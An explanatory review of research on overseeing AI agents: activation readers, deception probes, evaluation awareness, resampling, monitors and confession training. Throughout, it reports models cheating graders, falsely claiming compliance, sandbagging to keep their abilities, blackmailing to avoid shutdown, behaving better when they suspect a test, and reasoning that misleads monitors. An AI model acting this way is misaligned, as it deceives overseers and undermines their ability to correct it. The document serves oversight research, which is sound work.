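Training did remove material that was merely irrelevant. In a separate run, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. Repeating the same sentence for every activation uses up space and gives the reconstructor no information. A false claim can still help the reconstructor if it is false in a consistent way, for instance if texts about exercise reliably produce wrong statements about exercise books.

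Another possibility is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA using only the part of each guess about the end of the text, it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

These were small NLAs, trained on a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, even though its reconstruction score (FVE) was lower, at 0.61. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that what an overseer reads is true.

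An accurate description can still have the wrong emphasis, because the test gives higher scores to descriptions that cover whatever varies most between activations. Suppose the billing agent's card-data number has a variance of 9 and its ticket number a variance of 1. A description that conveys the card-data number exactly and omits the ticket leaves an error of 1 out of a total of 10, for an FVE of 0.9, even though the decision depends mostly on the ticket. The head of engineering would again conclude that the agent cares mainly about protecting card data, this time because of a tool the agent had not influenced.

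The content of the descriptions also depends on where in the network the researchers look. Descriptions taken near the midpoint of the deliberately trained Haiku model included its tendency to exploit its grader, while those taken about two thirds of the way through often included its individual habits but not the motive behind them.

An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Overseers therefore have to choose which parts to read, and the model's written reasoning may influence that choice.

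### Looking for an intent that may not exist

A probe for deception can find an intention to mislead only if the network represents one. NLAs have picked up something that looks like such an intention. On one training task, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction and added a note falsely claiming it had obeyed. The NLA described the note as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output did not mention this.

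A sincerely biased agent may have no such intention. If the billing agent sincerely underrates the risk of double charges and writes that the risk is minor, a perfect deception probe would correctly give it a low score. The head of engineering would be wrong only if she took the score to mean that the change was safe.

In a smaller case, a reader might easily see intent where there was none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model had already worked out the correct answer, 491, and gave it without mentioning the tool's different result. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, since nothing earlier suggested a plan to deceive.

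In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind use a scale of deception from research on animals to examine what a detector would need to find. A stick insect deceives predators through its appearance alone. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and then whine when it doesn't need to go out, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe.

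Smith and colleagues want a detector for deception like the poker player's, because an agent that plans around its overseers could also defeat ordinary tests. They expect by default that simpler forms of deception rely on separate mechanisms, so a detector that reliably caught bluffing might not respond to the dog's deception at all. The billing agent could easily be like the dog if training taught it only that talk of encryption tends to come before approval.

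A researcher can distinguish a habit from a deliberate strategy by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably following a habit. Similar tests can work on AI models, but a single transcript usually isn't enough to tell. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained on loan applications with a reward that favoured certain nationalities. It learned to summarise applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have done so to conceal its reasons, or by reflex, without any awareness of why. Smith and colleagues consider a reflex more likely because the training was so narrow.

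The agent's network might also contain no single pattern corresponding to the bias. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. The program can do this without an internal representation of a discovered attack, because each one can emerge separately from the search. An agent's preference for finishing tasks could similarly influence hundreds of small judgements without producing a consistent pattern for a probe to detect.

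Probes can still help if researchers define bias by its effects rather than by intent. Mirtaheri and Belkin counted reasoning as motivated if a hint had changed the answer, and their probes could partly predict those cases. They could tell whether the hint had changed the answer by comparing runs with and without it. But the billing agent's preference for closing tickets comes from its training, so nobody can delete it from the prompt to see what the agent would otherwise have decided.

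### Why honest and deceptive examples are hard to label

Researchers disagree even about what counts as an example of deliberate deception, which should be an easier target for probes. Training or testing a probe requires clearly honest and clearly deceptive cases, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them.

Many of the supposed examples of deception may be roleplay. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It may have been portraying a character who lies rather than trying to deceive the user.

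The researchers asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most of the MASK prompts unconvincing and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn its attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the answers don't prove that it had noticed before anyone asked.

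This also makes the strong probe results of 2025 harder to interpret. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt casts the model as Alpha, a trading bot that can act on a tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. If the model takes this as a request to play a dishonest character, a probe that fires has detected role-play. The same probe may or may not fire when a model is really trying to fool its overseer.

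In other cases, the model may be following an awkward instruction. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help him do serious harm, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. A simple scoring rule would label this as deception, but a model trying to trick the user probably wouldn't have told him so.

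Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, its claim to be Qwen was honest, though the same claim would be a lie if Gemini made it under a different prompt. By contrast, when a model was playing a MASK character, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always restored its usual identity.

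One way around these problems is to label examples using the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But every example labelled deceptive would then contain talk of deception, and the probe might learn to detect only that talk. Researchers would also have labelled silent deception as honest, even though that is what the probe is most needed to catch.

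Another approach is to look for statements the model represents as false, whatever its reasons for making them. Smith and colleagues think such a detector would also catch strategic deception, perhaps with the help of follow-up questions, because deceiving someone requires the ability to assert falsehoods. This works against a liar, but less well against the buyers in Rogers and colleagues' land experiment, who answered a direct question with a misleading truth and could have answered a follow-up the same way.

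A more general difficulty is that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, which makes it hard to infer its beliefs from its behavior. People can usually do this with an animal because they can guess what it wants. The attacks by Mythos 5 fit a model that believed its targets were simulated, but they also fit one that didn't much care. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a given probe works on the kind of deception that matters most, though they don't claim that deception probes must fail.

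### Raising and lowering a concept on request

A model may also have some control over what activation tools find. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence and told them either to think or not to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activation pattern for aquariums was stronger when the models were told to think about them than when they were told not to, but it was above its normal level in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the topic had a similar effect to a direct instruction.

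Ji-An and colleagues tested a wider range of patterns in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025). They adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers showed open models a series of sentences, each labeled with how strongly a chosen pattern had been active, then asked the models to shift that pattern in one direction or the other. Models did better with more examples, with patterns that had a clear meaning, and with patterns that accounted for more of the variation in their activations. They could report or control only a small part of what their activations contained.

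That small part may matter more than its size suggests, because overseers build probes for concepts with clear meanings, such as encryption or honesty, and models control the patterns for those concepts best. The aquarium experiment also suggests that models can strengthen a concept more easily than they can remove it, just as emphasising a topic in written reasoning is easier than avoiding it completely. To look concerned about encryption, a model would only need to strengthen a concept.

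In both experiments, researchers told the model what to do, so neither shows that models adjust their activations for a reader without being told to. Kavka's billionaire demanded an intention, which is much more than an active concept. A model can have a strong activation pattern for aquariums without believing or intending anything about them. A well-designed probe for intentions would have to distinguish an intention from an active concept, and testing whether it does would require the reliable examples that Smith and colleagues found missing.

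### Reading evaluation awareness from activations

Anthropic already uses activation tools to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pick 50 random tokens from a model's responses, get an NLA description for each, and have an AI grader decide whether each description refers to a test. If any description does, they count the transcript as showing evaluation awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

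By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, even though it never mentioned a test in the destructive-action cases. Anthropic found such signs in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests. This is reasonable evidence that the tool tracks something real.

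The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because a single flagged token is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would count about 5% of unaware transcripts as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With one error in 100, the figure would be 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the rule arbitrary and use the results only to compare tests or conditions.

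The method can also miss awareness of being tested that is plain in the text. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote about a possible test more often than the NLA detected this awareness. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often skip the relevant passage, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement showed no sign of awareness.

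For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored the role that the model's awareness of being tested seemed to play in its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

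| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

This is a stricter standard than the one behind AISI's figure of 96% for a pre-release Mythos 5.2, since a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. But a judge can connect awareness to a choice even if no one has shown that the model would have chosen differently without it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the overseer can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

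*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open models, used a linear probe to find patterns associated with awareness of being tested, then strengthened or weakened those patterns to see how the models' behaviour changed.

Henry recounts a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then weakened patterns in its activations that they thought carried this suspicion. The model wrote about tests less often, and weakening some of the patterns led it to take the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though the rate stayed between 0 and 5% in most settings. Changing random patterns had neither effect. Even the highest rate was below the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test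 mainly reminded the model of its principles.

Changing the prompt is an easier way to measure the effect, and anyone with access to a model can do it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, the line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. It made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. These are tentative results from a single artificial environment, and peralice chose a line that seemed likely to have a large effect.

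In both the Sonnet and Fable experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were in a test, so their test results would make them look safer than they are. That belief can also make a model behave worse, in which case tests would make it look less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. An overseer who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts can't tell whether the tests overstate or understate the model's safety.

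## Checks that do not depend on what the agent emphasises

More careful reading won't always solve these problems. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026) presents nine tasks in which the written reasoning leaves out or misrepresents what drove a model's behaviour. Leading AI monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them. An overseer can learn more from tests whose inputs she chooses herself:

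| Check | What goes in | Result that points to bias or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | Single pieces of evidence, shown to a new copy of the model | The copy reads the evidence differently from the agent |
| Resampling | The transcript with one fact edited | The edit changes what the agent writes but not what it does, or the reverse |
| Chosen questions | A paused transcript and a question from the overseer | The answer shifts with the wording or the stated reader |
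| Random points | Passages or actions drawn by lot | The sample looks different from the highlights |
| Two monitors | The same run with and without its reasoning | The reasoning turns an alarm into a pass |

### Showing the evidence to a fresh instance

Suppose the billing agent found a log showing that some older accounts have two card records, and called this a minor issue. The head of engineering can show the log to 20 fresh copies of the same model and ask how serious the risk of double charges is. If 15 of them call it serious, the model can recognise the problem, and something about the agent's situation led it to judge the problem less serious. Anthropic found this kind of gap with Mythos 5.

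The milder reading may be justified, because the agent may have seen an earlier file that made the log less worrying. *Why did my model do that* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that avoids this problem, because the model had the full context both times it was asked. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to find a secret number using hints that were right only 70% of the time. In 77% of runs it cheated by reading the number from a file. Asked in the same conversation whether this was legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When it judged the full run from the outside, it never said yes.

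A fresh copy has the same weights as the agent, so if the bias doesn't depend on the situation, both will have it and the check will find nothing. The check can also miss facts that are alarming only in combination, such as one log showing duplicate card records and another showing that the new code charges every record. It takes little compute, since a run of 2,000 actions needs only 2,000 short queries, but someone has to decide what to ask about each piece.

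### Editing the evidence and resampling

The head of engineering can change whether shipping would satisfy a preference that came from training, even though nobody can delete the preference itself. She reruns the agent from just before its decision, telling it in some runs that a colleague has already closed the ticket and in others that the change leaves card details unencrypted. Suppose the agent ships the change in 90% of unedited runs, 35% of runs where it is told the ticket is closed, and 85% of runs where it is told card details are unencrypted. She would then know that the ticket affected the decision far more than encryption did, whatever the agent emphasised in its reasoning.

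Singh and colleagues found a mismatch between the reasons Kimi K2.5 stated and the effects of those reasons. They asked the model to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors nearly every time and ethical concerns 84% of the time. Warnings fell to 35% of runs when the researchers changed the files so that the surveillance targeted vehicles instead of people, but only to 54% when the files instead stated that investors faced no risk. Protecting investors was therefore the most frequently stated reason but had the smaller effect. The researchers didn't test whether the model stressed that reason for its readers' benefit.

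An overseer could test whether the agent tailors its emphasis to its readers. She could tell the agent in half the runs that the privacy team will read its reasoning, and in the other half that the finance team will. She could then check whether its emphasis changes while its decisions stay the same.

Edits can mislead too, as Singh and colleagues show:

- **The edit may not work.** DeepSeek's R1 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would cost it its arithmetic abilities. The researchers suspected that it thought the user wanted a low score. After they added a line asking for its best performance, it still underperformed in 35% of runs. More thorough clarifications cut this to 6%.
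- **It may change something else.** Presenting the secret-number test as a casual game cut cheating from 77% to 57%. But it also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating.
- **A strong influence may hide a weak one.** Moving the surveillance company from Myanmar to Sweden cut warnings only from 65% to 59%. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons to warn investors, the same move cut them from 19% to 3%.

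Editing the reasoning itself is harder still. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios that tempt models to blackmail someone. Inserting sentences that the researchers had written themselves or copied from other transcripts had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Rerunning the model until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning had a much larger effect, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail completely. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses has no influence.

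Even an edit that stops the misbehaviour may not reveal its cause. Singh and colleagues also removed most of o3's underperformance on the arithmetic test by clarifying what the user wanted, and concluded that the model had been confused. A researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected in the comments that some combination of edits will almost always make misbehaviour disappear. The researcher also cited data from that study showing that o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when the score had other consequences. Singh and colleagues conceded that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly.

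Resampling needs many runs to detect small effects. Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations for each sentence they studied. If an agent ships about half the time, chance alone can produce a difference of 14 percentage points between two sets of 100 runs. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably would take about 1,600 runs of each version, and each run needs a convincing copy of the agent's environment.

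### Asking questions the overseer chose

An overseer can also pause a transcript and ask the agent about something it hasn't brought up. Anthropic found that asking for specifics could change the answer completely. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system. When researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a live commercial system, the model always conceded that the permission didn't. When challenged about treating evidence unevenly, the research model admitted at least some bias every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that its environment was real.

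These reversals suggest that the models could have reached better conclusions from what they already had. But a model may also reverse a conclusion just because someone challenges it, so the overseer should challenge some correct conclusions equally hard. Wording also matters, since Anthropic often got different answers to "What's going on?" and to a direct question about the internet connection.

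A denial is weak evidence of good behaviour. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat on hacking tests didn't consistently admit it when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. A sincerely biased agent is likely to repeat its mistake when asked about its own behaviour.

OpenAI has tested a standard follow-up request for a "confession", a report in which the model lists what its answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, gave these confessions to monitors in OpenAI's monitorability tests. In many tests, a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the chain of thought, though in some the confession improved the score. The researchers weren't surprised, because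 many of the tests measure whether a hint influenced the model, while confessions are about wrongdoing.

They also point out that a model might confess honestly to everything it is asked about, but not to things nobody knew to ask about. If the head of engineering asks only about encryption, she will get a true and reassuring answer. Asking questions takes little effort, and she can put them to copies of the agent so that they don't disturb the original run.

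### When a private answer isn't private

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when the question described its answer as a private note, although Anthropic's researchers in fact collected the answers. A gap like this is useful evidence that a model's answers depend on who it is told will read them. But the test requires telling the model something false, which may make it less useful in future.

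Models learn from text about how people test them, and Anthropic has published this experiment. If later models learn that people read "private" notes, their public and private answers may become more alike even if they still tailor both. An overseer could mistake this for greater honesty. Models might also stop believing true promises, such as a promise that admitting a mistake won't lower their score.

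Careful wording doesn't solve this. "The operators won't read your answer" may be literally true if only the safety team reads it, but it would mislead just as the buyers' answers did in the land experiment. The sellers lost trust in the buyers once they learned the truth.

Testers already mislead models whenever they present a simulated company as real, so one more false statement may be justified when they are investigating a serious attack. For routine checks, the overseer can stay honest by actually sending some answers to the finance team and others to the privacy team, or by promising only that an answer won't affect the model's score and keeping that promise.

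### Reading points chosen at random

The most striking passage in a model's reasoning may have little effect on what the model does. In the blackmail experiments, some models wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and reran the models until the idea no longer appeared, but this had almost no effect on whether the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

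When passages are chosen at random, what the overseer sees doesn't depend on what a monitor flags or a summary includes. In the billing example, the ticket takes up 5% of the reasoning. A random sample of 20 sentences has a 36% chance of missing it, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. But about 60% of the sampled sentences will still be about encryption, because a random sample usually has roughly the same proportions as the full text.

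The head of engineering would do better to sample from something the agent didn't write, such as a list of the accounts its change affects. Three favourable results drawn at random from that list would be much stronger evidence than three the agent had picked. She can also edit the transcript at random points and rerun the agent from there. Macar and colleagues mostly inserted sentences at the most influential points, but found similar results at random ones.

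Random sampling takes little effort but often misses rare events. If only 3 of an agent's 2,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a 7% chance of including any of them.

### Comparing two monitors

Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor that sees only actions and their results flags 16 of the harmful runs and 200 harmless ones. A second monitor, which also reads the reasoning, then checks those 216 runs. It clears 190 of the harmless runs and 6 of the harmful ones.

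| What happens when the monitors disagree | Harmful runs caught | Runs that people review |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning monitor overrules the other | 10 | 20 |
| People review the disagreements too | 16 | 216 |

Letting the reasoning monitor overrule the other monitor saves a lot of work, but it misses six harmful runs, all of which the reasoning monitor misjudged because of the reasoning it read. Reviewing the disagreements catches those six if the reviewers judge correctly, but it takes 196 extra reviews. At 15 minutes each, that is 49 hours, or about eight hours for each additional harmful run caught. It would be better for reviewers to judge the actions before reading the reasoning, since it might mislead them too.

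With the second rule, people review as many runs as they would without the second monitor, but they know which to review first. Half of the 20 runs that both monitors flag are harmful, compared with 3% of those on which the monitors disagree. Even 3% is about 15 times the rate among all runs.

The action-only monitor also missed four harmful runs. Suppose the reasoning monitor read the remaining 9,784 runs and flagged two of those four, along with 98 harmless ones. Reviewing those 100 runs would bring the total number of harmful runs caught to 18. This matters because actions alone may raise no alarm, as happened with Anthropic's research model.

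Actions can become less informative as models change. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies looped models, which reuse the same layers. Monitors without access to the reasoning did much worse than monitors with it. In several examples, more loops led to shorter answers that no longer explained the influence of a hint, although the reasoning still did. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe action-only monitoring as a minimum for oversight that isn't sufficient on its own.

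Young suggests a simpler comparison that flags any difference between a model's reasoning and its visible answer. This would miss influences that appear in neither text, and Young doesn't report how many harmless runs it would flag.

### Keeping readers' reactions out of the reward

Developers can also try to prevent the problem in training, for example by grading what the agent did without showing the grader its reasoning, probe scores or NLA descriptions. In Google's small experiment for Gemini 4 Argon, a model stopped mentioning much of its cheating when the reward process could see its reasoning. Even if the grader never sees the reasoning, a developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one its monitors flag least often may have selected the version whose reasoning best reassures the monitors.

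Under this precaution, a developer who finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning can't penalise it, but can still repair the task that rewarded cheating. The precaution also doesn't prevent bias. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, the rewards didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, and the models still learned to make excuses.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first will do when the input changes. If a change removed the encryption and the billing agent shipped anyway, its long passage about encryption would mislead the second model and receive a lower reward. The method works only for changes the researchers think to include.

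A model could also game such a reward by copying its final answer into its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests for this with its own reward for informative reasoning. When the researchers deleted the copied answers, monitors did almost as well as before. There is also tentative evidence that the training made the reasoning more faithful. On one set of programming tasks, for example, before this training the model often described a general solution and then wrote code that worked only for the tests.

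### Training models to confess

OpenAI's confession training rewards the model separately for its main answer and its confession. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it cheated. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is then usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task succeeds 10% of the time and tricking the grader succeeds 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward on average. Denying it afterwards might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a truthful confession can point to the exact lines of code used to cheat, and if the judge accepts this more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

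To test the idea, the researchers gave the model tasks with strict word counts and used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, so the judge became worse at spotting failures there. The same judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy rose during training to nearly 100%.

Confessions are better at revealing deliberate cheating than biased reasoning. Models confessed less reliably when they had failed because they were confused, and an agent that sincerely underrates the risk of double charges doesn't know it has anything to confess. Confessions can also omit the motive. On a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score.

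A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post raised a more general problem. Suppose a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession down. The model would then score better by confessing to something minor instead, which would be selective transparency in a channel built for honesty. Barak and colleagues replied that they are exploring ways to give the judge more computing power and are heavily penalising omissions. With these numbers, a full confession would score better only if the penalty for a detected omission were more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession (5% divided by 0.1%).

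### Rewarding a model for accepting failure

Anthropic's "alignment environments" reward the right action instead of a report about it. In one type, researchers make an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. For example, a billing agent would be rewarded for leaving a ticket open when such an obstacle prevented it from resolving the ticket.

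Anthropic tested the effect by resuming Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of these tasks. On its 10-point scale, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at that point, 2.8 after this additional alignment training, and 4.1 in the released model. This is good evidence that training can reduce the bias, although the scenarios were simulated and another model did the scoring. Anthropic also changed some rewards for the released version, such as adding a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the extra tasks may not account for the whole difference.

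Training on impossible tasks could encourage models to make excuses for giving up, unless it also includes difficult tasks that only look impossible. Anthropic originally worried that impossible tasks made models lazy, though it now doubts that they were particularly responsible. Excuses for giving up made up 19% of the biased reasoning it flagged in Mythos 5's training.

### Whether the remedies teach models what readers like

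This training could also teach a model what its overseers want to see. A model rewarded for accepting failure might learn to do so only when a task looks like a test, and a model rewarded for confessing might learn which faults its overseers reward it for admitting. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for their study of oversight. The experts disagreed about whether such training will carry over to real use, because a model might behave well in training just to earn the reward.

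One reply is that some rewards are harder to earn with words alone. In an alignment environment, a model that writes a thoughtful paragraph about its limits and then works around the obstacle gets no reward. Barak has also suggested, in the discussion of confessions, that training could make honesty a reflex that a model follows even when it has a reason not to. Nobody has yet shown that this reflex would hold in a highly capable model.

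Some evidence also suggests that reasoning can improve without training aimed at the test. Anthropic wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning before it investigated the incidents, yet its newer models scored better on a measure it built afterwards, so their training can't have been tuned to that measure. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks, so further improvement on those tests will be weaker evidence.

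Developers can hold some checks back and never use them to set rewards or choose between versions of a model. This becomes harder when a model fails one of these checks, because if the developer adjusts the training until the model passes, the check has begun to shape the model. The developer then needs a new check to find out whether the problem is gone.
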